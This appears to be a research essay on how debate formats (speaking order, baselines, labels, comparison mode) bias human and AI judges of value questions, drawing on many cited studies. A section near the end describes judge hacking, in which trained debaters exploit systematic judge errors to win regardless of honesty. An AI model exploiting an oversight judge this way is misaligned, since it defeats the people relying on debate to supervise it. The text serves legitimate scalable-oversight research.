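A first-speaker advantage is still plausible in this format. The opening speech introduced the reader to the case, and the rules banned new evidence from the rebuttals, so the last speaker couldn't bring up a decisive fact too late for anyone to answer it. The team's method of adding tricks may also have weakened the replies. They rewrote one side's later speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so a second speaker could be answering an argument that the reader never saw in that form. This can't explain the gap in the debates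 without tricks, because nobody rewrote those.

To separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story, the team would need to run each story's debate in both orders and show each version to a different group of readers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The second speaker in the moral debates could answer everything the first said and raise new points until the end. Game theory predicts an advantage in that position. The last speaker in the detective debates could also reply, but only with evidence already covered in the debate. Both results could be correct if the advantage of speaking last depends on whether the speaker may raise new points. In the hospital example, A's advocate would gain more from speaking last if the rules allowed the final speech to include a new fact about patients' trust.

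The judges were different too. A person reads a debate from beginning to end, remembers some of it and may form a view of the case early on. A language model has the whole text available when it answers, but it can still favour one end of the debate. In 2024, Liu, Liu and He reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to pick the side that spoke last when judging debates. Both models are long out of date, so the finding is mainly useful as a warning that a model's verdict can depend on speaking order.

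We can't attribute the conflict between the two main experiments to the type of judge, because the experiments also used different questions and rules. Liu and colleagues also showed their debates to six language models to check that each trick could change at least one model's verdict. Comparing those models' verdicts with the readers' would show whether people and models respond differently to the same texts, but it would not separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

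A model's verdict also depends on whether it judges an exchange or joins it. In the 2026 experiment on unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues gave AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, either a correct or a mistaken starting belief, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it in panels of three. Among judges who started with the correct belief, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate and fell to 84.7% after the discussion. Among those who started with the mistaken belief, it fell from 10.9% to 3.9% and then rose to 15.3%.

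Reading the debate thus moved these judges further towards their existing beliefs, while discussion moved some of them away. When the panel didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When it had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The team varied which belief came first in the transcripts the judges read and reversed the order in the second round, so reading order is unlikely to explain the difference. Such conformity can help whoever speaks first in a discussion, but it is no reason to expect the first advocate to win a debate before a separate judge.

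Two effects can also work against each other within a single debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Policy A wins these shares of hospital debates:

| Format | A's advocate first | A's advocate last |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 54% | 46% |
| Sequential | 48% | 52% |

In the simultaneous debates, coming last loses a debater 8 points because the judge prefers what it reads first. In the sequential debates, coming last gains a debater 4 points. The chance to reply must therefore add about 12 points, with the judge's preference cancelling 8 of them. An experimenter who ran only the sequential debates would see a small order effect and might conclude that neither influence mattered much.

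The 2025 study of moral questions used both formats, with the same four debaters and the same judge. But when rating the debaters, it averaged the verdicts from simultaneous debates over the two page orders instead of comparing the two.

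## Can the format settle a value verdict before any argument is heard?

The judges in those experiments read a debate before giving a verdict, so both the arguments and the format could have influenced them. A stronger claim is that the format can decide the verdict on a value question no matter what the debaters say.

The format can settle a verdict before any argument is heard only if it can sway a judge who has heard none. Suppose a judge reads only the agreed figures for the hospital, and chooses Policy A 70% of the time when A is the baseline but 45% of the time when B is. The choice of baseline then makes a difference of 25 percentage points before anyone speaks.

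A format can also change how a judge weighs the same arguments, for example when the order of two finished speeches is swapped. Or it can change which arguments the debaters make. An advocate who knows she will speak last, for instance, can save her best fact until then. These effects may be unfair to one side, but the judge is still responding to arguments, so the result wasn't settled in advance.

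The format settles the verdict only if its effect lasts through the debate and is large enough to decide the outcome. Even a large effect before any arguments are heard doesn't prove that. If a good debate removed the 25-point difference, the baseline would have given A an early advantage that didn't change the verdict.

### Value questions with nobody arguing

Much of the evidence on comparisons and baselines comes from experiments without advocates. The students who priced dinnerware and the models that divided a safety budget responded to short descriptions. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested the effect of an even smaller detail, whether an option is labelled A or B.

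Won and colleagues wrote 18 dilemmas in which no law or contract required either choice. Eight were about trade-offs at work. Nine language models read the dilemmas in Korean and answered each one 40 times with a single letter. In half of the trials, the team swapped the letters for the two choices, so a model that responds to the content should change its letter. The team calls it a position lock when a model mostly gives the same letter both ways.

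| Model | Dilemmas with the same letter both ways, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

A model picking at random would also look locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas, so Sonnet 5's score could be due to chance. Opus 4.8's score probably isn't, because it answered B all 40 times on one dilemma, which a model picking at random would do about once in a trillion attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose B in 95% of its answers.

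The format effect is largest on a fully locked dilemma, where the judge picks the same letter whichever way the options are labelled. If a judge always answered B about the hospital, the consent policy would win every time it was labelled B and never when it was labelled A. Averaged over both labellings, it would win half the time, so the judge would look perfectly balanced.

The models locked on to a letter in fewer dilemmas when the team changed how it ran them. Opus 4.8 did so in 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line program, in seven when the team connected to it directly, and in four with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 18 to four with reasoning. Four is no more than an undecided model would produce by chance. A debate judge that reasons before answering should therefore be less likely to lock on to a letter, although these models never judged a debate. Won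 and colleagues point out that people often switch reasoning off to save time or money.

Requiring a single-letter answer can itself create a verdict. When the team connected to Opus 4.8 directly, the model refused to choose in about 10% of its answers. In some of these, it objected that one letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. It stopped refusing once the team added general instructions like those developers give AI agents. A debate format that requires a winner may similarly produce a verdict from a judge that would otherwise have declined.

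In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) changed how they asked for a verdict but kept the options in the same order. The dilemmas came from the same Reddit forum as the quarrels in their group discussions. Four older models each chose one of five verdicts about who was to blame, then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the team repeated the original question unchanged, the models' verdicts differed on 8.3% of the dilemmas.

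The comparison with 8.3% probably exaggerates the effect. For the tests of wording, the team chose posts so that four of the verdicts were equally common, which overrepresented difficult cases. The 8.3% comes from the full collection, where more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. A changed verdict also may not reverse the outcome, since a model may switch from blaming the poster to blaming everyone. But the effect is unlikely to be only noise, because GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on just 3.9% of the dilemmas but changed 39% of its verdicts when the team moved the instructions.

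Reasoning seems to help less with this problem than with position lock. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, on a larger set of posts. Perhaps reasoning helps a model keep track of what A and B stand for, but small differences in the request still affect how readily it blames someone.

Some inconsistency in verdicts has causes other than the format. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, the models produced more of these cycles than random variation could explain. An experimenter therefore needs to know how much a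 judge's verdicts vary within one format before attributing a changed verdict to the format.

### When the judge already has a view

A judge that strongly favors one verdict may give it regardless of the format or the arguments. In the 2025 study of moral questions, the judge gave its usual verdict in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing.

In the 2026 experiment on unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues also tested a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge with correct and mistaken starting beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. The table shows how often the judge picked the true statement.

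| Starting belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| Mistaken | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

A two-sided debate left the judge slightly more attached to its starting belief. In consultancy, a single advocate argued for the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half, and moved the judge in both directions. This may be because a judge in a debate can always find an argument for what it already thinks. If that also holds for values, a judge who leans towards consent would usually stay with Policy A after a debate, but B's advocate might persuade her if he spoke to her alone. The choice between debate and consultancy would then matter a great deal, even for a judge with a strong prior view.

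These were factual claims, however, and the beliefs came from an instruction that also told the judge to revise them if it heard strong enough reasons. Other models responded differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the mistaken belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. Human judges also became more accurate, so a prior belief does not always determine the verdict.

A format can make it easier for a judge to act on a first impression. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges could end a debate whenever they liked, and stopping too early was a central reason for their mistakes. Some stopped after one round, and others stopped immediately after changing their minds. The study suggests requiring at least one more round in both cases. On a value question, nobody could call an early verdict a mistake, but the judge would still have missed the replies.

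### What a fixed push can do

A simple model shows how the same format could decide one debate and barely affect another. It is only an illustration. Suppose that a format adds a fixed amount d to the log-odds that Policy A wins:

log-odds of A in this format = log-odds of A in a neutral format + d

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the comparison, the baseline and the speaking order each added d = 0.6 in A's favour.

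| A's chance in a neutral format | With one push of 0.6 | With three pushes of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 24% |
| 30% | 44% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% | 86% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

One push raises A's chance of winning by 15 percentage points in an even debate, but by only two points when A was already almost certain to win. Three pushes raise A's chance from 30% to 72%. But a judge who starts with a 5% chance of choosing A would still usually choose B after three pushes, and it would take about five to bring her to an even chance.

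A single effect could plausibly produce a push of 0.6. In the safety-budget experiment, the status-quo label added between 0.3 and 0.9 to the log-odds, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also used log-odds to estimate how rhetorical tricks affect human judges. The average shift they found, 8.6 percentage points, corresponds to a push of roughly 0.35 in a fairly even debate.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit the general pattern. When they edited the text of the posts, verdicts were about twice as likely to change on dilemmas where a model's answers already varied a lot as on those where its answers hardly varied.

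A 50% starting point can describe two different kinds of judge. One is undecided every time. The other reasons from one set of values in half of her verdicts, choosing A 95% of the time, and from different values in the other half, choosing A 5% of the time. Chawla and colleagues argue that language models often behave in this second way, as if switching among several consistent rankings. A push of 0.6 would raise the undecided judge's share of verdicts for A from 50% to 65%, but the other judge's only from 50% to 53%, since 95% becomes 97% and 5% becomes 9%. The same calculation applies to a panel of people divided into two firm camps, so a panel that splits evenly on the hospital might be very hard for a format to move.

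No source establishes that the effects of comparison, baseline and speaking order add up. They might overlap, because if caution already makes a judge favour the baseline, the speaking order may not make the judge any more cautious. One could also weaken another, for instance if a side-by-side comparison made the judge think less about which policy came first. The effects could also favour different policies. If the baseline and the comparison each add 0.6 to A's log-odds of winning and the speaking order subtracts 0.6, A's chance rises from 30% to 44%, and B still usually wins. Liu and colleagues tested each of their four tricks in separate debates, so their results can't show whether two influences on the same judge add up.

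### An experiment with real, empty and missing arguments

An experimenter could test the strong claim by using all eight combinations of the three format choices. The judge considers the hospital's policies together or one at a time, either A or B is the baseline, and A's advocate speaks either first or last. When the judge considers the policies one at a time, she gives the first a mark out of 100 before learning about the second, and the policy with the higher mark wins.

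Each format would run with no arguments, with empty arguments and with real ones. With no arguments, the judge would read the question and the agreed facts and give a verdict. The order in which the two policies appear on the page would replace the speaking order. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a similar condition, in which the judge answered the question without help.

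Empty arguments would have the length and confidence of real speeches but give no reasons. A's advocate might say that A is clearly the better policy and that any fair judge will agree. If the last speaker still gained an advantage, the advantage couldn't come from a good reply.

A test with real arguments would need two versions. One would use the same set of speeches in all eight formats. In the other, the debaters would know the format and write new speeches for it. Comparing the two would show how much of the format's effect comes from what debaters choose to say.

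The table gives invented results for four possibilities. Each figure is A's share of verdicts in the format that helps it most minus its share in the format that helps it least, in percentage points.

| What the format does | No arguments | Empty arguments | Same real speeches | New real speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the verdict in advance | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Gives a head start that arguments remove | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
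| Changes how the judge weighs arguments | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Changes which arguments debaters make | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Actual results would be a mixture of these, and even a format with no effect would show some difference by chance.

Testing only the hospital question would not be enough, because the result might depend on something peculiar to that question. With 200 different value questions, each used once in every format, there would be 1,600 verdicts for each kind of argument. An experimenter could then estimate the baseline's average effect by comparing 800 verdicts with the other 800, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. To test whether effects add up, for example whether the baseline matters more when its advocate also speaks last, the experimenter would have to compare four groups of 400, which doubles the standard error to about 5 points.

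Some of the questions should have a clear favourite, because evenly matched debates make it hard to tell whether pushes add in log-odds or in percentage points. Starting from 50%, two pushes of 0.6 in log-odds would give A 77% of the verdicts, and two pushes of 15 percentage points would give it 80%. Starting from 90%, adding percentage points would predict an impossible 120%. The experimenter should also swap the letters A and B within every format and report how often the judge picks the same letter after the swap. Otherwise, a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash could pick the same letter for all 200 questions regardless of their content, and the experimenter might not notice.

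### When the verdict becomes a reward

A format effect could matter more if developers use the verdicts to train models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests such training could make systems honest if the set-up rewards honesty. But training would also reinforce anything else the set-up rewards, such as defending the baseline.

Random errors by the judge are a smaller problem than errors that always favour the same side, because random errors favour each side about equally often and tend to cancel out. If a format gives the baseline's defender 65% of the verdicts in otherwise even debates, the defender will win about 650 of every 1,000, give or take 15. Asking the same judge to vote several times would give a more precise estimate of that 65%, but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

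Debate researchers already regard this kind of error as a weakness. According to the blog post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both the UK AI Security Institute's safety case and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

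In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of such errors judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just perform well on average. A small average format effect could then be misleading. Suppose the baseline hardly matters in debates about diagnoses but matters a great deal in debates about trust. An advocate who learns this from thousands of debates will talk about trust whenever she defends the baseline, and on a value question she might not have to say anything false to do so.

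What a model learns also depends on whether it chooses its own side. If developers assign the sides, a debater defending the baseline gets the same head start whatever it writes, so the head start alone doesn't teach it to argue in any particular way. But if the format has nearly settled the debate, a strong speech and a weak one earn almost the same reward. In the log-odds model, an argument that adds 0.6 to a side's log-odds raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points in an even debate, but by only two when that side already has a 95% chance.

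If the model chooses its own answer, as the author did in the DeepMind experiment, the head start can change what it recommends. Recommending the baseline earns an average reward of 0.65, and recommending the alternative earns 0.35. A model that learns to maximise its reward would then recommend the baseline nearly every time, even though the judge chose it only 65% of the time. Training could therefore amplify the judge's bias, though nobody has shown this for value questions.

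Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models and methods will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Their word limit would not remove an advantage that comes from the baseline, because a debater can defend the baseline as well in 150 words as in a longer speech.

Kovařík and Carey also warn that debaters may learn to exploit a "bug" in how the debate is implemented. For example, a rule that lets one side introduce new facts in the last speech might make little difference to debaters who have never practised under it. After thousands of debates, they might learn to save their most damaging fact for that speech. An experimenter who measured the format effect only before training would miss this, so the test with newly written speeches would have to be repeated during training.

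## Can a debate format be made neutral?

A designer would learn from such an experiment which format choices affect verdicts, but would still have to address those effects. Each of the usual remedies deals with one effect and leaves others in place.

### Simultaneous turns

When both advocates write at the same time, neither has the advantage of speaking last. But in the final round, each can still make a new claim that the other can't answer, and the judge has to assess both claims unaided.

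Simultaneous turns can also replace an advantage with luck. In the game with four facts, whoever spoke second could move the judge's estimate that B is better to 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose instead that both advocates must choose a fact at the same moment, and that the estimate stays at 0.5 if they choose the same one. Neither can do better than to pick at random. Neither side then has an advantage beforehand, but half the debates still end at an extreme, a quarter at 0.9 and a quarter at 0.1. The rest end at 0.5.

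The judge also has to read one side's speech before the other's, so any preference for what comes first or last remains.

### Swapping and averaging

When the two speeches in a round don't refer to each other, a designer can show the judge the debate in both orders, once with A's speeches first and once with B's, as Carro and colleagues did.

AI judges need to be checked for order effects. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order of two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of comparisons, depending on which of three small or older models was the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports lower rates of 12% to 15% for its stronger judges. But in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders, and so a different text each time, in 55.6%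 of pairs from one set of long texts. Debates are also long, so verdicts on them may be similarly affected.

Averaging the two orders cancels a judge's preference for a position, but it can hide a judge that has no other preference:

| Judge | A's share when A comes first | A's share when A comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly torn | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
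| Leans towards the last option | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers A | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Won and colleagues compare the second of these judges to a student who marks the first option without reading the question. Reporting the result for each order makes such a judge easy to spot. They recommend publishing a model's rate of position lock next to every average.

If a judge answers each order only once, the direction of the changes can help distinguish a position preference from indecision. A judge that answers at random will pick the first position both times about as often as the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries depended on order in 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 pairs and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts depended on order in 142 pairs, and it chose the second summary both times in 68 and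 the first both times in 38. Haiku strongly preferred the second position, while much of DeepSeek's inconsistency may have been indecision.

Averaging can also make a real preference look weaker. Suppose a judge would choose A 90% of the time if order had no influence, but order shifts the log-odds by 1.5 in either direction. A then wins 98% of the time in one order and 67% in the other, for an average of 82%. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect separately and removes it before combining AI judges' verdicts with human ones. In this example, subtracting the effect in log-odds would recover the 90%. No correction can recover a preference from a judge that always picks the first option, because its verdicts contain no information about the policies.

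### Why a sequential debate must be run again

A designer can't swap the speeches in a sequential debate, because the second is a reply to the first. For example, if A's advocate claims that patients refused, B's advocate might reply that most of them just lost the form. That reply would make no sense as an opening speech. To change the order, the designer has to run a new debate with B's advocate speaking first.

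Rearranging finished arguments can show the opposite order effect from rerunning a discussion with a new speaking order. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed teams of one stronger language model and two copies of a weaker one, which discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. When the stronger model spoke last instead of first, it had much less influence and the team was less accurate. Xu and colleagues contrast this with work by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged viewpoints that models had written independently and found that later ones had more influence. A designer who only rearranged finished text might therefore correct for the wrong bias. Neither experiment had a separate judge deciding between two fixed sides, so order may have different effects in an AI debate.

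Rerunning a debate can also change the verdict by chance, because the advocates write new speeches. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), GPT-4o agents argued about whether news items were real or fake. Reversing the speaking order changed only 12 of 200 verdicts (6%), and the team concluded that the system was robust. Some of those 12 might have changed even in the original order, but the team didn't report rerunning the debates that way to check.

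### Rotating the baseline

The designer can vary the baseline by running the debate with A, B or neither as the present policy. The version without a baseline is useful because averaging the other two can hide a preference. The judge who counted losses double chose whichever policy was the baseline, so those two verdicts average to a tie, but she preferred B when there was no baseline.

Even without the label, the judge may still have a baseline. If she knows that hospitals normally ask for permission, she may treat A as the starting point even though nobody has mentioned this practice. Han and colleagues tried something similar by renaming the "Affirmative" and "Negative" sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed nine of 200 verdicts. But a sceptic still responds to someone else's claim, so the new names may not have shifted the burden of proof.

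Rotation is also awkward when a real hospital already has a policy, because some versions of the debate will misstate which policy is in place and hide the real costs of switching. One solution is to ask "Which policy should the hospital have?" and list the cost of retraining staff among the agreed facts. The judge can still work out which policy is in place, but nobody has told her to favour it. The reversal test is an easier way to check a single judge's reasoning, but it only works for policies that can change by degrees.

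### Two modes and more options

A designer can check the effect of comparison by collecting both separate ratings and a side-by-side verdict, a method sometimes called dual-mode evaluation. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that AI judges sometimes preferred the answer they scored lower when they compared two answers directly, even when the procedure presented the answers in both orders.

Such a conflict doesn't show which mode is more reliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average scores that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave to two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the same models had to compare the answers, they still picked winners, and many of those verdicts were unstable. Rating answers separately doesn't remove order effects either, because an AI judge's score can depend on the order in which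 the instructions list the possible scores (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026).

Adding options such as Policy C gives a compromise a chance to win, but it also makes decoys and cycles possible, and someone still has to decide which options to leave out.

### Panels of judges

A panel can correct its members' mistakes if they make different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) shows how much this matters. If a panel has K members whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it provides about as much information as this many independent judges:

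K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. Copies of a single model are even less independent, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. At a correlation of 0.95, ten copies would be worth barely more than one judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which twelve models compared chatbot answers that people had also judged. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

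Independent votes would not solve the problem if the format pushed every judge the same way. Suppose the baseline label gives A a 65% chance of winning each judge's vote in an otherwise even debate. A would then win the majority of nine independent votes 83% of the time, so the panel makes the format effect larger. A better design labels A the baseline for half the judges and B the baseline for the other half. With ten judges, A can expect 3.25 votes from the first half and 1.75 from the second, for a total of five.

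In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra AI judges reduce the influence of order. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 judging alone gave the same verdict in both orders for 82.1% of answer pairs. This fell to 71.5% after one exchange with a critic, and two more exchanges hardly changed it. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the first judge, which may explain some of the drop.

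It worked better to have the judge read assessments from four models before reaching its own conclusion. GPT-4o-mini then gave consistent verdicts for 85.4% of pairs in a second set, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone. With only two assessments, consistency was generally lower than for a single judge. Ma and colleagues also tried a critic built to ignore the order of the answers, and after three exchanges with it GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent than it had been alone.

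Carro and colleagues tested whether adding judges makes debate verdicts more accurate, but their results don't show whether it reduces format effects. Combining people's votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while discussion after the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Spotting a trick might protect human judges. In the detective-story experiment, the 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may have been more likely to see bias in the side they had just rejected. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, which could make a judge assess the evidence and the replies before deciding.

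### Letting the judge abstain

Judges can also decline to give a verdict when they are unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts were left.

Nobody can measure accuracy like this on the hospital question, and a judge's confidence doesn't reliably show whether the format affected the verdict. A judge who is 90% confident in A when A comes first may be 90% confident in B when the order changes.

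Some formats rule out abstention. The judges in *Debate-to-Detect* divided seven points between the sides on each of five criteria, and because the total of 35 is odd, one side had to win. In all 12 debates where the verdict changed with the speaking order, the score moved by no more than five points. Some of these were probably close debates that a format that allowed ties would have reported as undecided.

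### How many runs a full set of swaps needs

For Policies A and B, a full set of swaps combines these choices:

- which policy's advocate comes first (2)
- whether A, B or neither is the baseline (3)
- which policy has which letter (2)
- which AI model argues for which policy (2)

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. In a simultaneous format, the models write six debates, and the judge reads each in four ways. In a sequential format, they write 12, because every change of speaking order requires a new debate. Separate ratings add 12 runs, since each model argues for each policy alone, once as the present policy, once as a proposed one and once with no label.

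The number of debate versions grows quickly as policies are added. With n policies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has 24 side-by-side versions. The side-by-side format alone therefore has 12n(n − 1) versions, which is 72 for three policies and 240 for five.

One verdict per version isn't enough to tell a torn judge from a firm one. Ten verdicts for each of the 24 versions would make 240, which is feasible with an AI judge. A person who has read one version will remember it, so every human verdict needs a new judge. With 50 people per version, one question would require 1,200 people. A designer could estimate the average effect of each choice from a balanced half of the versions if the effects don't depend on one another.

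### Is it fair to toss a coin?

Many designers will want a method that takes less computation. The sample code in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) picks an order at random, then runs the comparison once.

Choosing the speaking order at random gives each side the same chance of getting the better position, so the advantage is shared about equally over thousands of debates. That may be fair enough in training, where neither policy would get more reward on average because of the order. Football teams also accept a coin toss for ends, but they change ends at half-time.

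But the hospital may hold only one debate. Suppose A wins 90% of the time when its advocate goes first and 30% when its advocate goes second. Then in at least 60% of debates, the opposite coin toss would have reversed the verdict. If B won and a patient asked why the hospital was reading her records, the reason might be that the coin toss had put B's advocate first.

Letting a coin flip decide the order may do little harm when the judge is torn because it finds both policies acceptable. But a judge that always picks the first option will do so even when that policy is terrible, so the coin flip could lead to a verdict for the terrible policy.

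### Treating a flipped verdict as undecided

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stricter rule for AI judges. The judge compares the options in both orders, and the designer accepts a verdict only if it is the same both times. Otherwise, the result is a tie. This seems sensible if verdicts flip mainly when the options are close, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistency to small differences between the options.

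Comparing only two verdicts is a weak test, because a judge who chooses at random will give the same verdict twice half the time. Requiring the same verdict in all 24 versions is too strict. A judge who chooses A 95% of the time in every version would give the same verdict in all 24 only about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). A more workable rule would be to run each version several times and check whether the same policy wins most of the verdicts in every version.

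The rule also needs a plan for undecided cases. If the hospital keeps Policy A whenever the verdict flips, A becomes the baseline again. An advocate for A who can't win might then try to make the debate so close or confusing that the verdict depends on the order.

### What a designer can't balance

Every debate has some order, because the judge can't take in all the words at once. But a procedure made up of many debates can be neutral between A and B in the limited sense that swapping their places everywhere would only swap their chances of winning. Random or fully swapped orders, letters and baselines meet this condition, even though no single debate does.

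Separate and joint evaluation are not symmetric, so averaging them does not make the format neutral. Suppose A wins 70% of the time on separate ratings and 45% in a direct comparison. Using each mode half the time would give A 57.5%, but nothing makes an equal split the fair one. Choosing which options to include raises the same difficulty, because there is no complete list from which to draw at random. The designer therefore has to give reasons for both the evaluation mode and the list of options.

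A format can change the judge's verdict for a good reason, such as giving her better information, as it can when it shows her 200 and 300 diagnoses together. Calling the question undecided because her verdict changed would then ignore what she has learned.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives evidence that comparison can add information of this kind. The team had GPT-5 score 7,000 pairs of answers. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although a reference standard favoured one. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and reached an accuracy of 78.5%. The winners it chose were mostly real, unlike many in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but the team needed the reference standard to know that.

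The hospital case has no such standard, but the debate's designer can test whether missing information explains the difference. The designer could tell the judges who rate each policy separately how many cancers similar hospitals find and what the rival policy would achieve. If their ratings then favour the same policy as the direct comparison, they had probably lacked information. If the results still differ, comparison may be changing how much consent matters to the judges, and the designer has to say whether it should. The order of two finished speeches gives judges no information about patients or cancers, so a verdict that changes with the order can't be defended as better informed.
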